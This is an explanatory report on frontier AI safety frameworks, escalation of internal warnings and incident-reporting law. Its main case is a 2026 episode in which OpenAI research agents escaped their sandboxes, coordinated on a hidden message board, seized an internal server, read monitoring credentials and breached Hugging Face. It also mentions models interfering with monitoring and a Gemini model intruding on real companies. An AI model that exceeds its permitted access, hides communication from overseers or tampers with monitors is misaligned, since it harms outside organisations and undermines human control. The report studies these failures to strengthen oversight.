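A company that decides its model is dangerous may not tell the government. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared companies' promises to do so. Anthropic said it would notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than the ASL-2 safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" relevant information if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found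 no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic's promise depended on the ASL system, which the 2026 policy covers only in an appendix of notes, so the 2025 wording is weak evidence of what the company would do now. Google DeepMind stated only an aim, and it would decide for itself whether a risk was unmitigated. OpenAI still has no such clause in its Preparedness Framework. Its newer governance framework provides for reporting incidents to the authorities where the law requires it, but a worrying test result doesn't usually count as an incident.

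| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical | CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds below them |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Management, with a Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 policy; a trust can request outside review | Internal governance bodies |
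| What follows | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Safeguards and a Risk Report | A response plan after an alert, and safeguards at the critical level |
| Promise to tell government | None | Firm in 2025, but linked to the older safety levels | An aim in 2025, for unmitigated and material risks |

California's law also requires large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, as METR explains. These summaries are normally due every three months, which is a long time if a model's abilities are growing quickly.

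### How far below the danger level should an alert be?

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and the measured ability doubles every four months. The ability then grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between tests, so a model that scores just under the alert threshold today could score almost 1.7 times the threshold at the next test. To make sure the model triggers an alert before it reaches the dangerous level, the developer should set the threshold at 1/1.7, or about 60%, of that level.

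The general formula is

alert threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−t/d),

where t is the time between tests and d is the time in which the ability doubles. If the company wants to keep training while it installs new safeguards, it should add the installation time to t.

| Time the alert must cover | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month between tests | 84% | 79% |
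| 3 months between tests | 60% | 50% |
| 3 months between tests, plus 2 to install safeguards | 42% | 31% |

These figures don't allow for error in the test. If a test may understate a model's ability by 20%, the 60% line should drop to 48%. A lower line will cause more false alarms, so a developer may do better to test more often or to stop training when a test triggers an alert. If training stops, the line no longer has to allow for the two months of installation.

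Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also recommends a significant gap between the abilities that staff must report and those that should stop work, though for a hypothetical project run by the US government. She would require reports at regular intervals, after a given increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a predefined list. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Earlier company frameworks called for new tests each time effective compute grew by a factor of two (OpenAI), four (Anthropic) or six (Google DeepMind). If ability rose in proportion to effective compute, the corresponding alert thresholds would be 50%, 25% and 17% of the dangerous level. But the true relationship is poorly understood, and an ability may appear too suddenly for any formula based on steady growth to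 give enough warning.

The calculation also requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Most test scores do not provide such a scale. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly is not necessarily 60% of the way to being dangerous, and a perfect score does not show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

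On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was preparing for release that summer. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The model later achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

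Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It also said it would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

Some of that summer's delays resulted from an incident that did not involve Astra. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company then paused certain training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, along with many Astra workloads that had not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

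On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The company worried that the ExploitBench problems might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These assessments are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score because they closely resemble what the threshold describes, although OpenAI ran and judged them itself.

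The September decision mainly affected how OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later extend them to defenders through an access programme. It also added monitoring that can stop a task and trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests where people tried to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

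It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and committed to halting development until it had specified a Critical standard. In mid-August it still described the revision as future work. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and the September announcement did not mention a revised framework. OpenAI could reasonably answer that its new security requirements were the missing standard, and that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical while the smaller-scale work was under way. But outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the safeguards against.

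OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and it has held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. However, it says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

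### Treating uncertainty as a crossing

OpenAI's August response followed a precautionary rule. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had. The reasoning resembles the expected-cost rule for police referrals. The precautionary rule also gives a company a reason to improve its tests, since a test that could reliably rule out the dangerous ability would let work resume.

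The rule can burden both developers and users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its training systems, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. It warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, those users would have lost its help for little benefit.

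Warnings can also become less informative if developers often escalate as a precaution. As models improve, developers will find it harder to rule out dangerous abilities, so they will give more models the higher classification. A government that hears only that a model is "being treated as Critical" cannot tell whether the company has seen it break into a hardened system or has merely run out of difficult tests. OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by announcing its uncertainty in August and its finding in September. When other developers warn governments or the public, they should also say whether they have found a dangerous ability or have only been unable to rule one out.

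A company can also avoid the burden by accepting weaker evidence that a model is safe, so it matters who decides how much evidence is enough to rule out an ability.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by not putting in place the misalignment safeguards required for a High cyber model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or escaping its controls. The group alleged that OpenAI had also broken California law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

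OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. The company's tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

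The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. Its cybersecurity entry mentions long-range autonomy only to explain why High ability is dangerous. The safeguards listed beside that explanation require protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. But the framework does allow a company to argue that a model is safe from misalignment because it cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could have used its evidence to make that argument, in a report that would also have had to state the remaining risk and any important limitations. Instead, it treated the evidence as a reason the requirement did not apply.

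OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had applied its precautionary rule to autonomy, it would probably have used the safeguards. It may have believed that the proxies were good enough to rule the ability out, but outsiders could not easily check this.

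The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. This is a good argument under either reading, because a company that explains its rule only at release can choose the explanation that suits the product. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. The attack on Hugging Face five months later showed why safeguards against an agent's own misconduct matter, but it doesn't show what the framework required in February.

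The same problem affects other companies. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores measure written commitments and involve subjective judgement, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests. Stricter commitments seem feasible, because a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

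Some flexibility is sensible because rules written before anyone has seen a dangerous model may turn out to be wrong. But competition can lead companies to use that flexibility to lower standards across the industry. OpenAI allows itself to reduce safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Before doing so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. If several companies had such a clause, each could keep weakening its safeguards in response to the others while staying slightly safer than the least safe company. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could at least not relax a regulator's limit to keep up with a rival.

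OpenAI now presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that satisfies California's law. The new framework repeats the definitions of High and Critical cyber ability under different names, but it replaces the list of safeguards required at each level and the instruction to halt development with a promise of "appropriate" protection. The Preparedness Framework remains public, so critics can still hold OpenAI to it, but a complaint like the Midas Project's would probably be harder to bring under the new framework.

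## How does a warning inside a company reach someone who can stop the work?

When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, senior staff know that results are coming and they will have to make a decision. But a warning about a model's conduct can arrive at any hour, and the first person to see it is often an engineer or an on-call security analyst with little authority. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They interrupted the tests only once, for about two days.

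### From detection to restart

A warning usually has to pass through six steps:

1. An automated monitor raises an alert, or an employee notices something odd.
2. A responder triages the warning, which means checking quickly whether it is real and what caused it.
3. The responder rates its severity against written criteria. The rating determines how fast others must act and how senior they must be.
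4. One named person takes ownership of the case and gathers what every team knows about it.
5. Someone with the authority to stop the work decides whether to do so.
6. Someone with the authority to restart the work confirms that the company has found the cause and dealt with it.

An early mistake can make the later steps irrelevant. If a responder rates a serious event as minor, nobody with the authority to stop the work may hear about it. If nobody is responsible for the case, two teams can each hold half the evidence without knowing that the other has the rest.

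Companies should let fairly junior staff stop the work but require a senior decision to restart it. An unnecessary stop usually wastes some hours of computing time, while a premature restart can expose other organisations to an attack. In guidance published in October 2026, three US agencies also recommend that organisations resume a training run or test only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Staff should first check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also recommend written shutdown policies for cases where an agent acts outside its task, a control fails, or a monitor goes down or shows signs of tampering. Companies should also run drills and set up channels for incoming reports, according to National Law Review.

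### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The trouble began in May 2026, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. Many could install software from an internal service called Artifactory. The agents discovered that they could also use Artifactory to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. They did the same in June and July while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws.

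The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The published timeline records no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
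| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and removed the access that the agents had used |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | No alert, while agents broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
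| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, connected the two incidents and blocked the test from running |

By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only by comparing findings with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

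The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But an OpenAI team had seen the board in late May, and the responders to the June alert had worked out that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to move through the network. The June responders had identified much of the problem two weeks before the breach, so the warning got through triage but went no further than the severity rating. Because nobody treated the alert as a reason to stop the test, nobody was required to take charge of the case and ask whether other teams had seen anything similar.

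The on-call staff's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an agent that scans a network may appear to be just doing the test. The responders also seem to have missed the most alarming evidence. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI reports finding signs of this only on 5 July. Still, exchanging messages between separate runs was not part of the test, and the responders knew that agents were doing it.

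OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

No independent investigator has published a check of this part of the story. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The May sighting, the June decision and the repair of Artifactory all came earlier, so the public account of them comes only from OpenAI. The company probably did not invent such an embarrassing account, but it may have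 left things out. The account does not establish whether the team that noticed the agents in May tried to tell anyone. Investigators may find out, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Why repairing the outage hid the larger problem

On 5 July OpenAI's responders had a broken server and clear signs of a break-in. By the next day they had revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt the server and told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the flaw. This would have been a good response to an ordinary cyberattack.

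But the responders had blocked the agents' route without removing their reason for taking it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI later examined the messages that agents exchanged during the Hugging Face breach and found that 93% of the tasks discussed were among those 198. The tests resumed on 7 July with Artifactory still available to the agents. Early the next day the agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

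Training had probably made the problem worse, and rebuilding a server could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the breach during the weeks when agents could use the original message board. The company later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

The rebuild also wiped the message board, which was the clearest evidence that agents were working together. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so investigators could presumably have recovered the messages, but the leaders in charge did not know there was anything to look for.

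A technical inspection might not have prevented the restart. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so the repair would have appeared to work. The leaders needed to ask why the agents had taken over a server and what they would do the next time they got stuck. Someone who knew about the May sighting would have had good reason to ask these questions, because the agents had already got round their restrictions in a different setting.

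IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies decide in advance how to isolate a misbehaving agent, and that they investigate before restoring its access. It also recommends comparing logs across agents' sessions, because repeated probing or shared credentials may look harmless in any one session. These steps would have helped in July, but better logs alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had already discovered the message board twice.

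### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but the agents' conduct did not fit neatly into its safety or security categories. In August the company announced that it would add a protocol for misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. The protocol will define:

- which behaviour staff must escalate and how severe it is, including attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls
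- how a warning travels upwards, whether it comes from an automated monitor or an employee
- which security, safety and other teams must take part in the response
- who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart

The June alert would have met at least one of these criteria, because agents from separate runs were coordinating without permission. But in August, OpenAI described much of the protocol as still to be done. The published outline lists decisions that need an owner but doesn't name one, so outsiders can't tell whether the person who approves a restart is independent of the team that wants the results.

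In September OpenAI also gave researchers a way to report misalignment to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This addresses the failure in May more directly than better monitoring would, because a team had already noticed the problem and needed someone to report it to.

### The 30-minute rule

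Most of OpenAI's other changes concern automated alerts. Its monitors check a model's tool use and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. When a monitor flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any time of day. If the responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

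In June the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders need a good reason to let a test continue, and they pause it if they are unsure.

The expected-cost rule for police referrals shows why this makes sense. Suppose that an unnecessary pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and that a timely pause prevents $10 million of damage (both figures are invented). Pausing is worthwhile if the probability that the alert is real exceeds

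50,000 / (10,000,000 + 50,000), or about 0.5%.

A responder who thinks an alert is 90% likely to be false should still pause the work. If the company received 200 severe alerts a year, only four of them real, and paused for every one, it would spend $9.8 million on unnecessary pauses and prevent $40 million of damage.

The case for pausing weakens if alerts become so common that responders stop taking them seriously. A tired analyst who has dismissed 50 alerts may dismiss the next one in two minutes, and the 30-minute limit won't prevent this because the analyst will have met it. OpenAI could guard against this by having a second person check a sample of dismissed alerts.

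The rule also depends on what counts as a false alert. During a cybersecurity test, a responder might call an alert false because the agent was supposed to be attacking something. The on-call staff in June could have reasoned this way. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but that doesn't show staff would have stopped the test, because the June alert also reached them in time and they let the test continue. The rule will work only if responders check whether the agent crossed a boundary, even when the test explains its behaviour.

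The events of 19 July give some idea of what the rule could achieve. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause by 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the responders did not immediately know that the alert came from ExploitGym, so they might not have known what to pause.

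Stopping a model completely can take much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the breach, but six days later it found and shut down another version. Someone with the authority to stop a model therefore also needs an up-to-date list of where it is running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that since November 2026 OpenAI has had a central system that can halt research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them.

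Thirty minutes may still be too long. On 11 July, the agents posted working credentials on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could find them, 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from a Hugging Face server. If OpenAI takes 30 minutes to notify staff and the staff take 30 minutes to decide, an agent could have an hour to act before anyone stops it. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. If an agent breaches a critical boundary, an immediate automatic pause would be safer, and people could then decide whether to resume.

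OpenAI's new system has had at least one real test. In September a model reached the live internet from an environment OpenAI designed to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. This is a great improvement on June, although the account is OpenAI's own and an agent on the live internet is an unusually clear violation. TRT Haber reported that in October OpenAI disclosed further cases in which models interfered with its monitoring. OpenAI rated these cases below its top severity and did not stop them automatically.

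Severity ratings still matter under the new system because the strict rule covers only the most severe alerts. A responder or automated monitor that rates an event too low can still let the work continue. Companies should probably give interference with monitoring a high rating even when it causes no harm, because every later step depends on the monitors. The federal guidance supports this by treating tampering with a monitor as grounds for a shutdown policy.

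### How other developers handle internal warnings

Many developers have promised to halt work in some circumstances, but these promises don't cover a case like the one OpenAI's team noticed in May. The commitments METR found in companies' safety frameworks apply when a model gains a dangerous ability before the company has suitable safeguards. The team had seen a problem with agents' behavior, not their abilities: the agents were breaking rules. A company could therefore follow such a framework exactly and still have no rule for deciding whether to stop in a case like this.

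Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks are also often vague about who makes the final decision. This may matter little for a product launch, because there is time to sort out who should decide. But in an emergency, a responder may lose hours finding the right executive.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could anonymously report a suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The policy also provided for a way to take reports about that officer's own conduct to the board. This is sensible, because a reporting channel is of little use if it leads back to the person who caused the problem. But the channel was for breaches of the policy, and an employee who sees an agent doing something strange may not know whether there has been one.

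The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also took months to disclose similar incidents. It could be that nobody noticed, that staff noticed but did not escalate, or that leaders knew and chose not to publish. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so companies should publish when an incident happened and when each level of management learned of it.

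### When a manager blocks a warning

An employee whose manager dismisses a warning can appeal to a senior safety leader, use an anonymous channel, go to the board or contact the authorities. Each step makes retaliation more likely, particularly if so few people knew about the problem that the company can guess who reported it.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law's requirements for developers, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Employees are protected when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable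 cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right.

The law also shifts the burden of proof to the company if an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

These protections might not have helped the team that noticed the agents in May. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains servers might not qualify. Unauthorised internet access during training would also have been weak evidence of a catastrophe on that scale. California's general whistleblower statute covers other employees, but only for reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous practice may be legal. Early warnings are therefore the hardest to protect, because the employee cannot yet show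 how serious the danger is.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. This makes it difficult for a single manager to suppress a complaint, but it is too slow for an emergency. About 46 days passed between the May sighting and the Hugging Face breach. If a company passed on reports only once every 91 days, a report filed at a random point in the quarter would have had about a 50% chance of reaching the directors before the breach. A company could avoid this delay if any employee who saw an agent cross a boundary could page the same responders that an automated monitor would.

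The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can report internally or go straight to an authority. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. An organisation that receives an internal report must acknowledge it within seven days and respond within three months, which again is too slow for an agent that is already misbehaving. The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, not of danger in general. Staff at an American developer's headquarters would normally have to rely on US law.

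Some employees give up on internal channels and leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and publicly criticised the industry's approach to safety. He argued that specific rules and laws would not be enough unless companies' culture also changed. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees, because people determined to get round a rule usually can. He considers Anthropic's culture better than OpenAI's but still inadequate, based partly on his own conversations with staff.

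The June decision partly supports this argument, since OpenAI's responders had enough evidence to raise the alarm and chose to let the test run. But nothing in the public record suggests they were trying to get round a rule. They seem to have had no clear instruction to stop, and a rule that tells staff to pause can help a great deal when they are careful but uncertain. Culture matters more when pausing would hold up colleagues who are waiting for results, and a responder has to decide whether the evidence that an alert is false is conclusive.

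## What does the law require developers to report, and how fast?

Once a developer's senior managers know about an incident, the company's lawyers have to decide whether any law requires reporting it to a government. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". The three laws define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

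| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 calculations | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with at least 10^25 calculations |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
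| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, after the company learns that its model was involved |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

Reports under California's law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the 24-hour notice goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. According to the statute's text, as published by Counsel Stack, the office's form only has to ask for four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers may amend a report later but do not have to. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature,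 the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that does not name the companies.

The fine for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause, quoted in full in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but this clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

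In Europe, reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, as The Next Web reports. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The code's deadlines depend on the type of harm:

- 2 days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure
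- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A company must report a power cut sooner than a death, presumably because an outage or a break-in may still be spreading when the company finds out. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures.

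These deadlines apply only to companies that have accepted the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act does not set a deadline in days.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

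An event is a critical safety incident under the state laws if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage) becomes reality.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

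The first three kinds require actual harm. A single injury is enough for stolen weights or lost control. But if nobody is hurt, a developer does not have to report even the theft of its most dangerous model. This is a serious gap because stolen weights cannot be recalled, and by the time someone has used them to injure people, the government has lost most of its time to prepare.

The laws also leave out most of the warnings that developers receive about users. OpenAI would not have had to report the Tumbler Ridge account, even if its reviewers had believed an attack was coming the next day. The 24-hour rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and a person planning a shooting does not fit any of the four descriptions. A worrying test result does not fit them either, so OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6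 Astra was not a reportable incident. California's separate rule on summaries of risks from internal use might have covered that finding.

### Did state law require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach?

Arnold and Llerena checked whether the July 2026 breach met the definition. The breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind, deception. To count as deception, it would have to meet all three of that kind's conditions.

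The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But they may also have used every available route without trying to hide anything, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company could tell which. OpenAI's later account, which describes agents exchanging messages on an internal server and reading a monitoring tool's credentials, doesn't settle the question. Reading credentials is not deception, and OpenAI's staff had noticed the messages twice.

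The breach probably meets the condition about tests. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test hacking skills, not to see whether its models would deceive the company or attack a real business. Some of the same conduct had appeared in May during training, when agents were not taking ExploitGym.

Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. The breach was a long way from killing 50 people, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible damage to some extent. But there is a reasonable argument that the breach met the condition. Kodama and Chen explain that California requires large developers to manage risks including autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control, and the agents did both. An event can also demonstrate a danger without causing much harm, just as a small fire can show that a building's alarms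 don't work.

A company's lawyers could therefore decide in good faith that they had nothing to report. Suppose they see a 60% chance that a court would find deception, a 90% chance that the test condition is met, and a 40% chance that a court would find materially increased catastrophic risk. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that the breach is reportable is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 22%. These figures are invented, but they show how a definition that requires several uncertain conditions can exclude an event that comes fairly close to meeting each one.

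The deception condition also excludes some break-ins. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. If that is right, the model mistook its targets but did not deceive Google. The state laws would then require a report only if somebody was hurt, even though the three companies suffered the same kind of intrusion as Hugging Face.

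Shorter deadlines would not solve this problem. On 5 July, six days before the breach began, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of one of its internal servers. If that discovery had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to send a report by these dates:

| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, from 2027) | 8 July |
| 5 days (EU code, for cybersecurity breaches) | 10 July |
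| 15 days (California) | 20 July |

The first two dates fall before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the takeover had not injured anyone, so under the state laws it would have had to be reported only if OpenAI had recognised it as deception that demonstrated a catastrophic risk, and the leaders who handled it thought it was a broken server. A regulator notified on 8 July would also have had only three days to understand the notice and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests.

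### The EU's serious incident

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach does not fit easily into any of these categories. An AI platform is not obviously critical infrastructure, and downloading private code is an unusual form of harm to property.

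The code of practice fits the breach much better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. A company that has signed the code of practice would find it hard to argue that this breach was not serious, because the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. A company that has not signed could point out that the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity.

Sources also disagree about whether the Act applies to models under test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about this breach in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

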